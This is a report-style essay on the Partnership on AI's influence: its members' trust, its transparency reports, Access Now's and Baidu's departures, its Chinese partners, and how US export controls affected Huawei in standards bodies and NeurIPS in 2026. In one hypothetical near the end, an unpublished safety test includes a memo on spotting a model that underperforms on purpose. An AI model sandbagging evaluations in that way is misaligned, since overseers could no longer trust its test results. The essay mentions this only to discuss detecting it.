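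Trust between participants was one of the strongest themes in the interviews. Interviewees from every sector thought that progress depended on understanding what each organisation wanted, including how companies expected to make money. A media executive said that trust builds slowly, until people can work on a problem instead of defending their employer's position. A campaigner thought the conversations had to start early and continue. That has become harder because governments and the press now expect quick answers. One civil society interviewee had also noticed a change in companies' willingness to join such efforts.

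Interviewees were also doubtful about labels. Many thought "AI or not" was the wrong thing to tell an audience, because harmless edits use AI and editing without AI can deceive. They preferred information about who made a picture and what had changed in it, although some pointed out that viewers mostly want to know whether it is true. One person from the media had concluded from the detection contest that deploying deepfake detectors at all would be unethical. Most interviewees still wanted to improve labels and detection because they saw no better option.

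Some participants harshly criticized voluntary guidance. An industry interviewee who had worked on voluntary commitments called them ineffective at "motivating action of any kind", though useful for learning what the signatories wanted. A policymaker joked that companies love NIST because nobody enforces its guidelines. Others valued early guidance because it helped companies converge on a practice that legislators could later adopt, and some policymakers agreed that such work had informed their own.

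Leibowicz had worked at the Partnership since its beginning, led both projects and knew several of the interviewees. She discloses all this, and reports that the Partnership had no editorial control over the study. Several people declined to take part because of restrictions from their employers, which may have removed some of the frankest critics. The 13 participants had also chosen to spend time on the Partnership's projects, so they probably thought better of such work than most people in their fields. This makes their scepticism about voluntary promises more persuasive than their praise for collaboration. The interviews record opinions, so they cannot establish how many companies changed what they did.

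### The nearest thing to measured change

In April 2026 the Partnership published its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, which tracks how 13 developers inform the public about the effects of their models after release. Two of the developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are from China. The Partnership's researchers, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They looked at four practices: sharing data on how people use the models, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and breaches of policy, and sharing users' feedback. They divided these into 19 smaller activities, according to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*.

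The report builds on a similar exercise from 2025. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that developers published summaries of the incidents they detected or, with the early exception of Anthropic, shared usage data. A year later, they judged that the leading developers had made significant progress on usage data and moderate progress on the other three practices. They rated the remaining developers' progress on incidents as limited. The Partnership's summary rates those developers' progress on sharing usage data as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another, so the exact grades probably do not deserve much weight.

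The report does compare disclosure over time, but how much a developer publishes doesn't show how careful it is or how safe its products are. The report also doesn't show that the Partnership's guidance caused the progress. Anthropic, the model for good practice on usage data in 2025, was not a partner that year.

The Partnership could test its influence more directly by using information it already has to compare the progress of partners and non-partners. Seven of the 13 developers appear on its 2025 list of partners: the Allen Institute for AI, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other six, Alibaba, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Mistral and Stability AI, do not. Faster improvement among partners would be only weak evidence that membership matters, because the partners include most of the richest companies. The published summary instead compares "practice leaders" with "the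 rest of the field", so it doesn't show whether partners improved faster.

Some of the report's findings cast doubt on how much earlier guidance has changed. The Partnership issued its advice on data workers in 2021, but the 13 developers, who include DeepMind's parent company, Google, have published no research on risks of worker abuse or on how they source labour. They have warned of risks to entry-level workers. The public still cannot tell how common serious incidents are, six years after the Incident Database opened.

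An independent measure is less encouraging. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual attempt to quantify developers' openness (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), scores companies out of 100 on subjects including training data, risk reduction and economic impact. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average in 2025 was 40, a fall after earlier improvement, with the best group around 75. The 2025 edition introduced new questions, so some of the decline may reflect a harder test. The Partnership's report covers a narrower subject and a later period. Both results could be right if companies are publishing more about how people use their models and less about how they made them.

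Interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) suggest that disclosure is this uneven because developers often gave it low priority unless it helped to sell a product or satisfy a regulation. If so, the Partnership's guidance will have the most effect where customers already want the same disclosure or the law already requires it, and it will be hard to attribute any later improvement to the guidance itself.

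### Access Now's resignation

The best-known criticism of the Partnership's influence came from Access Now, a member that resigned in a public letter in October 2020, about a year after joining. Access Now wrote that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the Partnership. It valued the discussions but had seen no sign that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically.

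In the letter, Access Now also said it wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one. It argued that members disagreed so much that the resulting publications were of little use to a group with firm positions.

Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied in an interview with VentureBeat (2020) that changing industry practice takes time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. As evidence of early progress, Lyons cited Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in the deepfake detection contest and some companies' responses to the Partnership's work on fairness, but declined to name the companies that had responded to the fairness work. On facial recognition, Lyons said the Partnership decides case by case whether taking a position would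 be useful.

The policy complaint concerns a limit that any multi-stakeholder body would face. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, sold facial recognition, while the American Civil Liberties Union and two other members campaigned for bans. The Partnership could hardly have endorsed a ban without losing companies, or endorsed the technology without losing campaigners. It had opposed algorithms that help decide which prisoners to release, but that position did not threaten a core business of its largest funders. In June 2020, during mass protests over racial justice, public pressure led Amazon and Microsoft to suspend sales of facial recognition to police within weeks. The Partnership had taken no position on the issue.

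Lyons's reply did not refute Access Now's factual complaint about companies' attitudes. Taking part in a contest is a small change, and nobody can check an example that leaves the company unnamed. DeepMind's new rules for data work two years later are a better answer, because the company, the practice and the change are all known. But they address only part of the letter, since Access Now also wanted companies to consult civil society routinely.

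### Will the new tracking projects answer the complaint?

The Global AI Progress Hub and an annual report, Measures of Progress, which will assess the hub's entries, are meant to supply the missing evidence. The hub will begin with partners and later add other organisations and promises made at international AI summits. The Partnership on AI says the public will get access in spring 2027.

The early contributors include BBC StoryWorks, the BBC's commercial content studio, and the think tank New America, which ran a series of events on AI for "middle powers". Neither builds frontier models. The hub's categories follow the Partnership's new strategic plan, so the hub may also contain more information about jobs and human connection than about whether a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities.

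Partners are helping to fund the two projects and guide the report. Finlay said at the launch that the field needs a "verified" baseline. But contributors will write their own entries, and the Partnership has not announced any consequence for a false one. Older industry bodies that assess their members have often gone further.

Selection may be a bigger problem than dishonesty. A company that changed nothing has no reason to submit an entry, so a hub could make the industry look better than it is even if every entry is true. The transparency report avoids this by starting with a fixed list of developers, whether or not they are partners, and searching for what each has made public. Measures of Progress could do the same and show a blank entry for every company that offers no evidence.

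To answer Access Now, the report would also need evidence from people other than the companies. Data workers could confirm what they earned before and after a company adopted the sourcing guidance. Civil society groups could record when a developer consulted them and whether the developer changed anything as a result. Many such groups are members of the Partnership, which gives it an advantage over an industry forum. It could ask them for this evidence before the first report comes out.

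## Baidu and the other Chinese members of the Partnership on AI

None of the Partnership on AI's founding companies was Chinese. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google's business in China, protested in an open letter that it was "unreasonable" to work out rules for AI without inviting Chinese companies, according to Synced's *China Gets a Piece of PAI* (2018).

The first Chinese member was the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, which had joined by October 2017 and described itself as the first Asian institution to do so. Its representative, the speech-technology researcher Pascale Fung, proposed an Asian alliance for ethical AI at a meeting in Berlin that month. Fung also argued that ethical principles need to become practical guidelines that take account of each country's culture and history.

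### How Baidu joined

On 16 October 2018 the Partnership on AI (2018) announced that Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, had become its "first member from China". The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) was already a member, so the marketing research service WARC was more exact in describing Baidu's admission as the Partnership's entrance into mainland China.

Baidu and the Partnership had discussed membership for some months, according to Synced. It credits Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, with a key part in bringing Chinese and American organisations together on AI ethics. Zhang had previously led Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia. Critics had long accused Baidu's search engine of biased and over-commercialised results, and the company wanted to avoid a similar backlash over AI. Its founder, Robin Li, had just promoted four principles for AI, the first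 being that it should be "safe and controllable".

Baidu's AI leaders were going to join the Partnership's working groups, including the one on safety-critical AI, and contribute to research on policies and tools for responsible development. Zhang said the company looked forward to sharing its insights and learning from its international peers. Chinese companies were already using AI widely in healthcare and transport, so Baidu might have run into practical problems that American members had not yet faced.

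The Partnership on AI said that admitting Baidu began the Partnership's own entry into China, and it promised to add more Chinese members, both companies and civil society organisations. Terah Lyons, then its executive director, said that a discussion of AI's future without China was "an incomplete conversation".

The timing was awkward, because the United States and China were in a trade war in which technology was a central issue. CNN's *Silicon Valley is working with China to ease fears about AI* (2018) pointed out that Washington accused Beijing of stealing American companies' secrets and that China banned some of Baidu's fellow members. Chinese police were also using facial recognition to catch suspects at concerts. Lyons told Synced that the Partnership was not naive about these differences but saw them as a good reason to talk, and that it valued the views of people who opposed parts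 of China's political system. In a Guardian interview excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Lyons said Baidu was still "grappling internally" with how to handle the challenges of machine intelligence.

### What Baidu did as a partner

Hardly anything is on record about Baidu's work in the Partnership on AI. The Partnership's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) covers Baidu's only full calendar year as a partner and mentions the company once, in an alphabetical list of 23 companies. The report describes work on deepfakes, algorithms in criminal justice, documenting AI systems and visas for AI researchers, but mentions no contribution from Baidu. The Partnership also held a gathering in Beijing that year, but the report doesn't name the host or the guests.

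This silence is only weak evidence that Baidu was inactive. Most of the other companies also appear only in the list, and Baidu's staff could have spoken at working group meetings that left no public record. A few companies left more evidence of their involvement, such as DeepMind, which paid for a research fellowship on diversity in the technology industry. If Baidu changed any of its practices because of its membership, neither Baidu nor the Partnership seems to have publicised it, although both would have had good reason to.

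### Why it left

Baidu had let its membership lapse by June 2020, after at most 20 months. In a statement quoted by IndiaAI, an Indian government website, the company said that it shared the Partnership's vision and was "in discussions about renewing our membership". The quoted statement does not mention money, but Lyons said that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021.

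*Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites Wired's estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars for membership. It compares this with Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion, which is about $300,000 every ten minutes.

The Partnership's accounts suggest that Wired's estimate was about right, or slightly high. In January 2020 the Partnership projected revenue of $8.14 million for 2019. If its 23 corporate partners had supplied all of this in equal shares, each would have paid about $354,000. Its tax filing later showed revenue of $6.1 million, which would reduce each share to about $265,000. Foundations gave some of the money, and the founding companies probably gave more than those that joined later, so Baidu may well have paid less than either figure.

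Baidu could clearly afford the dues, but companies usually require someone to justify a subscription within a departmental budget. One with no obvious return was hard to justify in early 2020, as the pandemic spread. Zhang, the membership's most senior supporter at Baidu, had also retired in October 2019.

Six of the 22 companies other than Baidu on the Partnership on AI's 2019 list were also missing from the list it published in February 2021: Cogitai, Element AI, Ernst & Young, Health Catalyst, PayPal and Salesforce. Cogitai and Element AI were start-ups, and may have left because larger companies bought them. Even so, more than a quarter of the companies that had no reason to worry about the dispute between Washington and Beijing left within about a year, so Baidu's departure would not have been surprising in a calmer political climate.

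Many observers nevertheless blamed politics. DeepLearning.AI reports that experts believed rising tension between the United States and China mattered more than the fees. IndiaAI links Baidu's exit to American criticism of China over the pandemic, trade, Hong Kong and the detention of Uyghurs. At about the same time, the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI, a separate group of governments with a similar name. ETCentric gives the American motive in its headline, *U.S. Joins Global Partnership on AI to Check China's Power*.

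American law did not force Baidu to leave. In 2019 the US government had restricted trade with six Chinese AI companies by putting them on the Entity List, but Baidu was not among them. Any political pressure must therefore have been less direct. Baidu might have worried about drawing hostile attention in Washington, or about how Beijing viewed its membership of an American-led body. Neither Baidu nor the Partnership publicly gave such a reason, and the outside experts were inferring a motive from the timing.

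Criticism aimed specifically at Chinese AI firms could have made Baidu's membership uncomfortable for the Partnership too. Its members included Amnesty International and other human rights groups, and the US government cited human rights abuses to justify the 2019 listings. But there is no sign that the Partnership pushed Baidu out, and Lyons spoke warmly of the company's possible return.

On 30 June 2020 Open Invention Network (2020), a group based in North Carolina whose members agree not to use certain patents against one another, announced that Baidu had joined. This counts only modestly against the idea that Baidu was cutting its American ties, because protection from patent lawsuits has obvious commercial value and a patent agreement does not require a Chinese company to discuss surveillance with human rights campaigners.

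Baidu was most likely getting so little out of its membership that a tighter budget was enough to end it. Politics probably made the decision easier by reducing what Baidu could expect to gain from staying, but the public evidence cannot show how much.

### Whether Baidu came back

Baidu does not seem to have rejoined the Partnership on AI. It was missing from the list of partners published in February 2021 and from the list for 2025. By June 2021, the year of its hoped-for return, Baidu was leading an alliance of 36 Chinese technology companies, according to Table.Media's *Baidu forms AI alliance with DiDi, Huawei and Megvii* (2021). The alliance shows that Baidu was still willing to join consortia, but it did not replace the Partnership, because its members were developing AI applications together rather than writing guidance on safety and ethics.

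A temporary shortage of money cannot explain an absence of several years. But the absence does not show that politics was the real reason, because companies that leave the Partnership seldom return, whatever their nationality. None of the six other companies that left is on the 2025 list either.

The lack of a successor to Baidu is better evidence that politics matters. In 2018 the Partnership planned to recruit more Chinese companies, and Synced hoped that Baidu's example would encourage them. None appears on the later lists, even though Chinese developers have become far more important. The Pentagon has since accused Baidu, Alibaba and the carmaker BYD of supporting the Chinese military, according to a Fortune headline. That would make it awkward for American companies to welcome Baidu back, even where the law allowed it.

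### Chinese and Hong Kong partners now

Some coverage of Baidu's exit, including DeepLearning.AI's, stated that it left the Partnership without any Chinese presence. In fact HKUST stayed, and the number of partners with Chinese or Hong Kong connections has grown since. The Partnership's annual reports list these:

| Partner | 2019 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Yes | No | No |
| HKUST's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
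| Digital Asia Hub | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Concordia AI | No | No | Yes |

Digital Asia Hub is an internet research group founded in Hong Kong. The Carnegie-Tsinghua Center began as a joint venture between the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. It first appears on the list that no longer includes Baidu, so the Partnership gained a research centre with mainland links in the same year it lost its mainland company. Being listed does not show that an organisation is active, and the reports do not describe recent work by any of these three.

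Concordia AI is the newest of these members and the most relevant to the safety of advanced AI. It is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore that carries out safety research, advises leading AI companies and policymakers, and promotes international dialogue, including unofficial talks between experts. The Partnership announced on 7 October 2025 that Concordia AI and nine other partners had joined (Partnership on AI, *Announcements*). It said the new partners' home countries included China, almost certainly referring to Concordia AI. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, said that joining would increase the organization's impact through the Partnership's global community.

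The Partnership on AI's 2025 list, published in March 2026, includes no Chinese developer of frontier models. The five partners it announced together in 2026 also include none. They were the law firm DLA Piper, ELLIS Alicante, MLCommons, the Open Library Foundation and the Windfall Trust.

### Are advisers worth having without developers?

The Partnership includes Chinese researchers and advisers, but none of the Chinese companies that its guidance on frontier models is meant to influence. The researchers can explain how Chinese engineers and officials see a risk, but only a developer can decide to run a test, delay a release or give outside evaluators access to a model.

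Lee's objection in 2016 concerned this second group. Chinese companies have little reason to feel bound by rules that their American competitors helped to write and they did not, and the presence of a Hong Kong university does not change that. The Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* describes several ways for members to take part, including attending meetings, sitting on steering committees and applying the recommendations within their own organisations. Concordia AI can do the first two as well as any company, but it can't apply most of the 22 deployment guidelines because it sells no frontier model.

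Sceptics can add that Chinese developers don't need an intermediary, since the Partnership publishes its guidance online. Having members in China also makes a consortium look more global than it is, and its staff may become complacent about recruiting the companies that matter most.

The first reason to include advisers anyway is Fung's point about culture and history. Guidance that assumes American courts, customers and regulators may be of little use to a company in Hangzhou, and someone who works with Chinese developers can point this out before the draft is final. Concordia AI can also tell the companies it advises why the other partners settled on a recommendation and where they disagreed, which the published text may leave out. These explanations could help correct mistaken beliefs about what a rival is doing, which Askell and colleagues identified as one route to cooperation.

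Advisers may also stay longer. HKUST joined the Partnership about a year before Baidu and was still a member more than five years after Baidu left. Research institutions have less to lose commercially from a political dispute, and governments may be less alarmed by their foreign contacts than by those of a large technology company. Contact that continues while relations are bad could be useful when companies are ready to talk again.

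Baidu's membership weakens the argument that only company members matter. Baidu was a company, yet its 20 months of membership left no public evidence that any practice changed. Partners do not have to adopt the Partnership's guidance, so Baidu could have stayed until today without promising anything about how it tests its models. In a body that requires so little of its members, an active adviser may well achieve more than a passive company.

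That advantage disappears when the task is to make promises or exchange test results. Concordia AI could help draft a common rule on when to withhold a dangerous model, and could urge Chinese developers to accept it. If they refused, American companies that followed the rule would still face competitors that did not.

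## How US trade restrictions affect membership: Huawei and NeurIPS

American law could also make it harder for a Chinese developer to join an American consortium. The Entity List and the SDN list both restrict what an organisation in the United States may provide to listed companies, and a consortium mostly provides information. After the United States listed Huawei in 2019, hundreds of standards bodies had to work out what information they could still share with the company, which was one of their most active members. In 2026 the AI research conference NeurIPS misread the rules about Chinese authors. In both cases, organisations at first excluded more people than the law required.

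### When talking in a committee counts as exporting

On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. Huawei was then taking part in more than 400 standards organisations for information and communications technology, most of them based in the United States, according to *26 Consortia Request Department of Commerce to Exempt Standards Development* (2019), a post on a standards-setting blog.

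American export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which means the information needed to develop, make or use a product. Emailing that information abroad is an export, and explaining it to a foreign engineer in California can be one too. Most everyday technical information can go to an ordinary Chinese company without a licence. After Huawei was listed, sending it anything covered by the rules required a licence, including items in the lightly controlled catch-all category that the Commerce Department labels EAR99.

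Standards committees depend on members sharing unpublished technical work. Suppose an engineer at an American chip company circulates a draft proposing a faster way for two devices to agree on a connection speed. Someone from Huawei finds a flaw, and the two go through test results together. The finished standard will be public, but the draft and the results are not public yet, so in May 2019 sharing them with Huawei might have been an unlicensed export.

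The rules exempt published information, and standards bodies tried to qualify for that exemption. The IEEE's standards arm concluded that Huawei could keep taking part in any technical work that was also open to non-members. Most consortia admit only members to their working groups, so they could not safely rely on the same argument.

### How the standards bodies reacted

The SD Association, which sets the standards for memory cards, dropped Huawei from its membership in May 2019 and restored it within days. Other consortia suspended the company or confined it to non-technical activities, and Huawei protested to many of them.

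The IEEE was stricter in publishing than in standards work. In late May it barred Huawei employees from reviewing or editing papers for its journals, because reviewers see research before publication. Chinese academics objected, and the IEEE lifted the ban on 2 June after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

Overreacting was reasonable for a small organisation, because the penalties could exceed $1 million and include imprisonment. For example, a consortium might collect $15,000 a year from a member and see a 2 per cent chance that keeping it will bring a $1 million fine (the fee and the probability are invented). The expected fine is $20,000, more than the fee, so suspending the member looks cheaper, even without counting the risk of prison for the consortium's officers.

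The Commerce Department had issued a 90-day licence that let companies work with Huawei on 5G standards. It named only a few standards bodies, and it was unclear exactly which work counted as 5G. On 14 June 2019, 26 consortia, including the SD Association and the HDMI Forum, wrote to the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, asking for "a clear statement" that standards work was exempt if it was open to anyone and proceeded by consensus.

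The consortia warned that uncertainty was making the United States less attractive as a host for standards work. The RISC-V Foundation, which maintains an open design for computer chips, soon moved its legal home to Switzerland because its members worried about American trade policy. Moving protects a consortium only partly, because its American members must follow American law wherever they meet.

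### The exception for standards work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the Entity List, took a year to produce a rule. Its *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) let companies share some technology without a licence with Huawei and the 114 affiliates listed by then. The technology had to be EAR99 or subject only to anti-terrorism controls, which are among the lightest. The purpose had to be developing or revising a standard, and the sharing had to take place in a "standards organization". The Bureau borrowed its definition of that term from a government definition of bodies that work by voluntary consensus.

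The Bureau said the rule served American interests because Huawei was still active in international standards organisations, and American companies needed to take part too for their own proposals to get full consideration.

| Date | Who could receive information | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei and its affiliates | Work on 5G standards in a recognised body |
| June 2020 | Huawei and its affiliates | Work on a standard in a "standards organization" |
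| September 2022 | Every organisation on the Entity List | A "standards-related activity" meant to lead to a published standard |
| July 2024 | Anyone, as far as the Commerce Department's rules go | The same, with the standard already published or meant for publication |

The 2022 version also added software and some cryptography, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Relaxed to Aid Participation in Standards-Related Activities*. In 2024 the Bureau took qualifying exchanges outside the export rules altogether, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department BIS Issues New Rule to Help Safeguard US Role* explains. The Bureau reasoned that the security threat from American companies giving up leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology to listed companies (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Issues New Rule to Remove Export Control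 Barriers for Standards-Setting Activities*, 2024).

The exception still excludes anything under stricter controls. The Technology Trade Regulation Alliance, an industry group, complained that companies therefore have to classify each piece of information before sharing it, which other exemptions do not require (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). A university or charity in an AI safety group probably does not have staff who do this every day, as a large chip company does.

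### Four days in March 2026

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the most prestigious meetings in AI research. It also spreads safety norms through the code of ethics in its author handbook (NeurIPS, 2026). Under the code, researchers should consider how others could use their work to do harm, and should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. The code's reading list includes the Partnership on AI's guidance on data workers and on synthetic media.

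China presented more papers than the United States at NeurIPS 2025, and Tsinghua University overtook Google as the largest contributor, according to figures from the data tool AI World cited in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

On 23 March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS published its handbook for the year, which made submissions conditional on compliance with US sanctions and linked to a government database that listed dozens of Chinese organisations. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC were among those barred, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

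Two days later the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers and providing academic services such as reviewing (Caixin Global, *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants*, 2026). On 27 March the much larger China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding scholars' travel to the conference. It also decided that NeurIPS 2026 papers would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for its own projects (China Association for Science and Technology, *Statement*, 2026). The association accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges" (quoted in Tang, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*, 2026).

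The organisers gave way the same day. In their apology (NeurIPS, 2026), they blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and explained that the linked tool covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow. The conference went back to barring only organisations on the SDN list, which Baptista, reporting for Reuters, confirms was the earlier rule. The apology came soon after the association's boycott, but many researchers were also complaining, so it is hard to say how much the boycott achieved.

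The mistake came from mixing up lists. Huawei and SMIC are on the Entity List, but not on the SDN list. They are also on a separate Treasury list, which bars Americans from buying shares in certain Chinese companies because of alleged military links. That restriction doesn't apply to reviewing papers, but it is why the Treasury's search tool shows Huawei under the heading "Non-SDN". This probably explains the odd wording of NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, under which the conference will consider work from institutions that the government has categorised as "Non-SDN". The corrected page still wrongly places the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department.

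Even the narrower rule may be stricter than the law requires. The organisers treat peer review, editing and publishing as services that nobody may provide to an organisation on the SDN list. But US law exempts much exchange of information from sanctions, and in 2004 the Treasury told the IEEE that it could review and copy-edit papers from Iran without a licence. It is unclear how far that reasoning extends to everyone on the SDN list, and few conferences would want to risk a legal dispute to find out.

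### What the NeurIPS dispute left behind

The China Association for Science and Technology kept its position after the apology. Its penalty was narrower than some headlines suggested, because it still recognised the academic influence of NeurIPS papers if Chinese learned societies evaluated them fairly. But researchers had to guess how their own employers would react. One Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many peers had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. Others turned down invitations to help run peer review. According to Caixin Global, Jiang Nan, an associate professor at the University of Illinois, declined to review for the first time since 2020.

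These accounts date from March and April, before the May deadline for papers, so they describe intentions more than results. The best test would be to compare Chinese submissions and reviewers in 2026 with those in 2025. In 2025 the conference received 21,575 papers and used 21,921 technical reviewers, according to a fact sheet from NeurIPS (2025). If each paper needs four reviews, each reviewer writes about four. If a quarter of the reviewers refused, the others would have to write more than five each, but that would fall back to about four if a quarter of the papers were also withheld. A boycott of reviewing alone would therefore have strained the conference more than the full boycott that the Federation asked for.

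In August NeurIPS (2026) announced that it received 477 workshop proposals, a significant increase over 2025. This is weak evidence that the dispute did little damage. The announcement has no breakdown by country, and the conference had expanded to three cities, so Chinese proposals could have fallen while the total rose.

The organisers kept Chinese researchers in prominent roles. Yisen Wang of Peking University is a tutorial chair, and Liu Tie-Yan, who heads a research academy in Beijing, is due to give an invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) reports that Liu is the first scholar employed by a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give one at the main venue. These appointments reflect what the organisers and a few well-established scientists wanted, but doctoral students who depend on the association's grants face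 a different choice.

The dispute may have a more lasting effect on Chinese conferences. After it, national scientific bodies asked the organisers of domestic AI conferences how they could become more competitive, a scientist involved in one of them told The Wire China. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". But Chinese and American researchers had begun to separate much earlier. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that AI research partnerships between the two countries peaked in 2019.

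### A legal test for a consortium

The two disputes suggest an order in which a US consortium could check whether it is allowed to share something with a Chinese member.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the member, or a company that owns half or more of it, on a US list? | Go to question 2 | Ordinary export rules apply, and most everyday information can go |
| 2. Is it the SDN list? | Provide nothing without legal advice or the Treasury's permission | If it is the Entity List, go to question 3 |
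| 3. Is the information public, or on its way to publication? | Share it | Go to question 4 |
| 4. Is the exchange part of work on a standard meant for publication, and is the information only lightly controlled? | Share it and keep a record | Get a licence or don't share it |

Ownership matters because the Treasury extends its restrictions on Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) to companies at least half owned by SDNs. The Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for the Entity List in September 2025 but suspended it for a year that November, so a consortium would need to check whether the rule is back in force.

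Asking the second question prevents most of the confusion seen at NeurIPS. The Entity List restricts what a company may receive, but it doesn't forbid the company to belong to a consortium, pay its dues or vote. Other US lists restrict share purchases or defence contracts and don't limit technical discussion. The standards exception is part of the Commerce Department's rules, so it gives no protection when a member is on the SDN list.

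US export rules treat sending a manuscript to editors and reviewers as publication if the author intends the work to become public. A separate exemption covers research whose results the researchers are free to publish. NeurIPS papers easily fit both descriptions, so a conference has little reason under the Entity List to turn away Huawei's authors.

### Sharing an unpublished safety test

A hypothetical consortium in California has five American developers and one Chinese developer that is on the Entity List. One of the American developers has written a test of whether a model can break into a company's network, and wants all six members to run it before their next release. The test consists of 200 tasks, a program that scores the answers, working attack code and a memo on how to spot a model that underperforms on purpose.

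The Chinese company is not on the SDN list, so it can remain a member and attend the meeting. But the test is not public, and its author does not want to publish it because developers could train their models on the tasks, making the scores meaningless, and criminals could use the attack code. The consortium is also not writing a standard. *Commerce Revises Export Rules on Entity List Companies*, a law firm's note on the 2022 rule, reports the Bureau's warning that one-on-one technical exchanges with a company on the Entity List will probably need a licence if they fall outside standards work, and the same reasoning applies here.

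The scoring program and the attack code are software. The memo probably counts as technology, since it would help someone develop a model. The tasks are harder to classify. If the company's entry resembles Huawei's, officials will start from a "presumption of denial" when considering a licence. Moving the meeting to Geneva would not help, because American export rules generally still apply to information from the United States after it leaves the country.

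Keeping the test secret therefore causes the legal problem, but the test would not be useful if it were public. The five American developers could share it confidentially, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do with other sensitive material, but the sixth developer would release its model without having run the test.

The consortium has some ways around this. It could publish the method, including the types of task, the number of attempts and the scoring rules, and let the Chinese company write its own 200 tasks. The two sets of scores would then be hard to compare, since one set of tasks might be easier. The consortium could also turn the method into a formal standard and discuss drafts under the exception, leaving out the attack code because some software for breaking into computers is under stricter controls.

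Test results can be easier to share than the test itself. A score, such as 60 tasks solved out of 200, probably doesn't count as technology, because nobody can build anything with it. The Entity List also doesn't generally stop Americans from receiving information, so the Chinese company could report its own tests and accidents to the others if Chinese law allowed it. The conversation becomes risky when an American engineer replies with advice on fixing the problem.

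### Does guidance count as a standard?

Most AI safety consortia write guidance and have never called themselves standards bodies, so the June 2020 rule's exception would probably have excluded them. It covered only exchanges within an organisation that met the government's definition. Under the newer rules, the exception depends on what people are doing. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* notes that the Bureau declined to limit the exception to traditional standards bodies or to exempt everything that happens inside them.

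The regulation, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Patents Standards-Related Activity*, defines a standard broadly. It includes any document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and the processes behind them, for common and repeated use, where compliance is voluntary. The Partnership on AI's 22 guidelines for deploying models seem to fit, since they are voluntary, the Partnership published them, and developers can apply them to many models. A listed Chinese developer could probably comment on a draft and hear the American members' technical objections, provided that nobody shared more tightly controlled information.

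A careful lawyer would still want written confirmation. A guideline on pay for data workers contains hardly any technology and so carries little risk, but one on securing a model against theft might lead members to discuss a company's defences in far more detail than the guideline needs. Staff could reduce the risk by circulating drafts in writing, telling members not to bring confidential details and keeping a record of what everyone received.

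American law therefore allows much more joint work on guidance than the consortia's current membership suggests. Baidu was on neither list when it left the Partnership. Zhipu, which has been on the Entity List since January 2025, could still help write a public document. Fear of breaking the rules may prevent more collaboration than the rules themselves. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side".

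### Why standards bodies kept their rivals

Standards bodies had strong commercial reasons to keep Huawei as a member. Members usually have to license the patents that a standard depends on, on reasonable terms. If a body expelled Huawei, the company could charge what it liked for those patents or refuse to license them. It could also sue, or back a competing standard. China had backed its own alternative to Wi-Fi, called WAPI, in the 2000s.

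The security risk also looked small. Sources consulted for *26 Consortia Request Department of Commerce to Exempt Standards Development* thought Huawei could hardly use a standard to plant a secret weakness in other companies' products, because engineers everywhere can read the finished text. Those sources worked in an industry that wanted Huawei back, but their point about public scrutiny is sound.

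AI safety groups have fewer such reasons. No American developer needs a Chinese competitor's patent to run a safety test, and none loses sales when that competitor misses a meeting. When Huawei's listing disrupted standards work, hundreds of American companies had money at stake and trade associations to lobby for them. If the law kept Chinese developers out of a safety consortium, the chance of an accident that could hurt everyone would rise somewhat.

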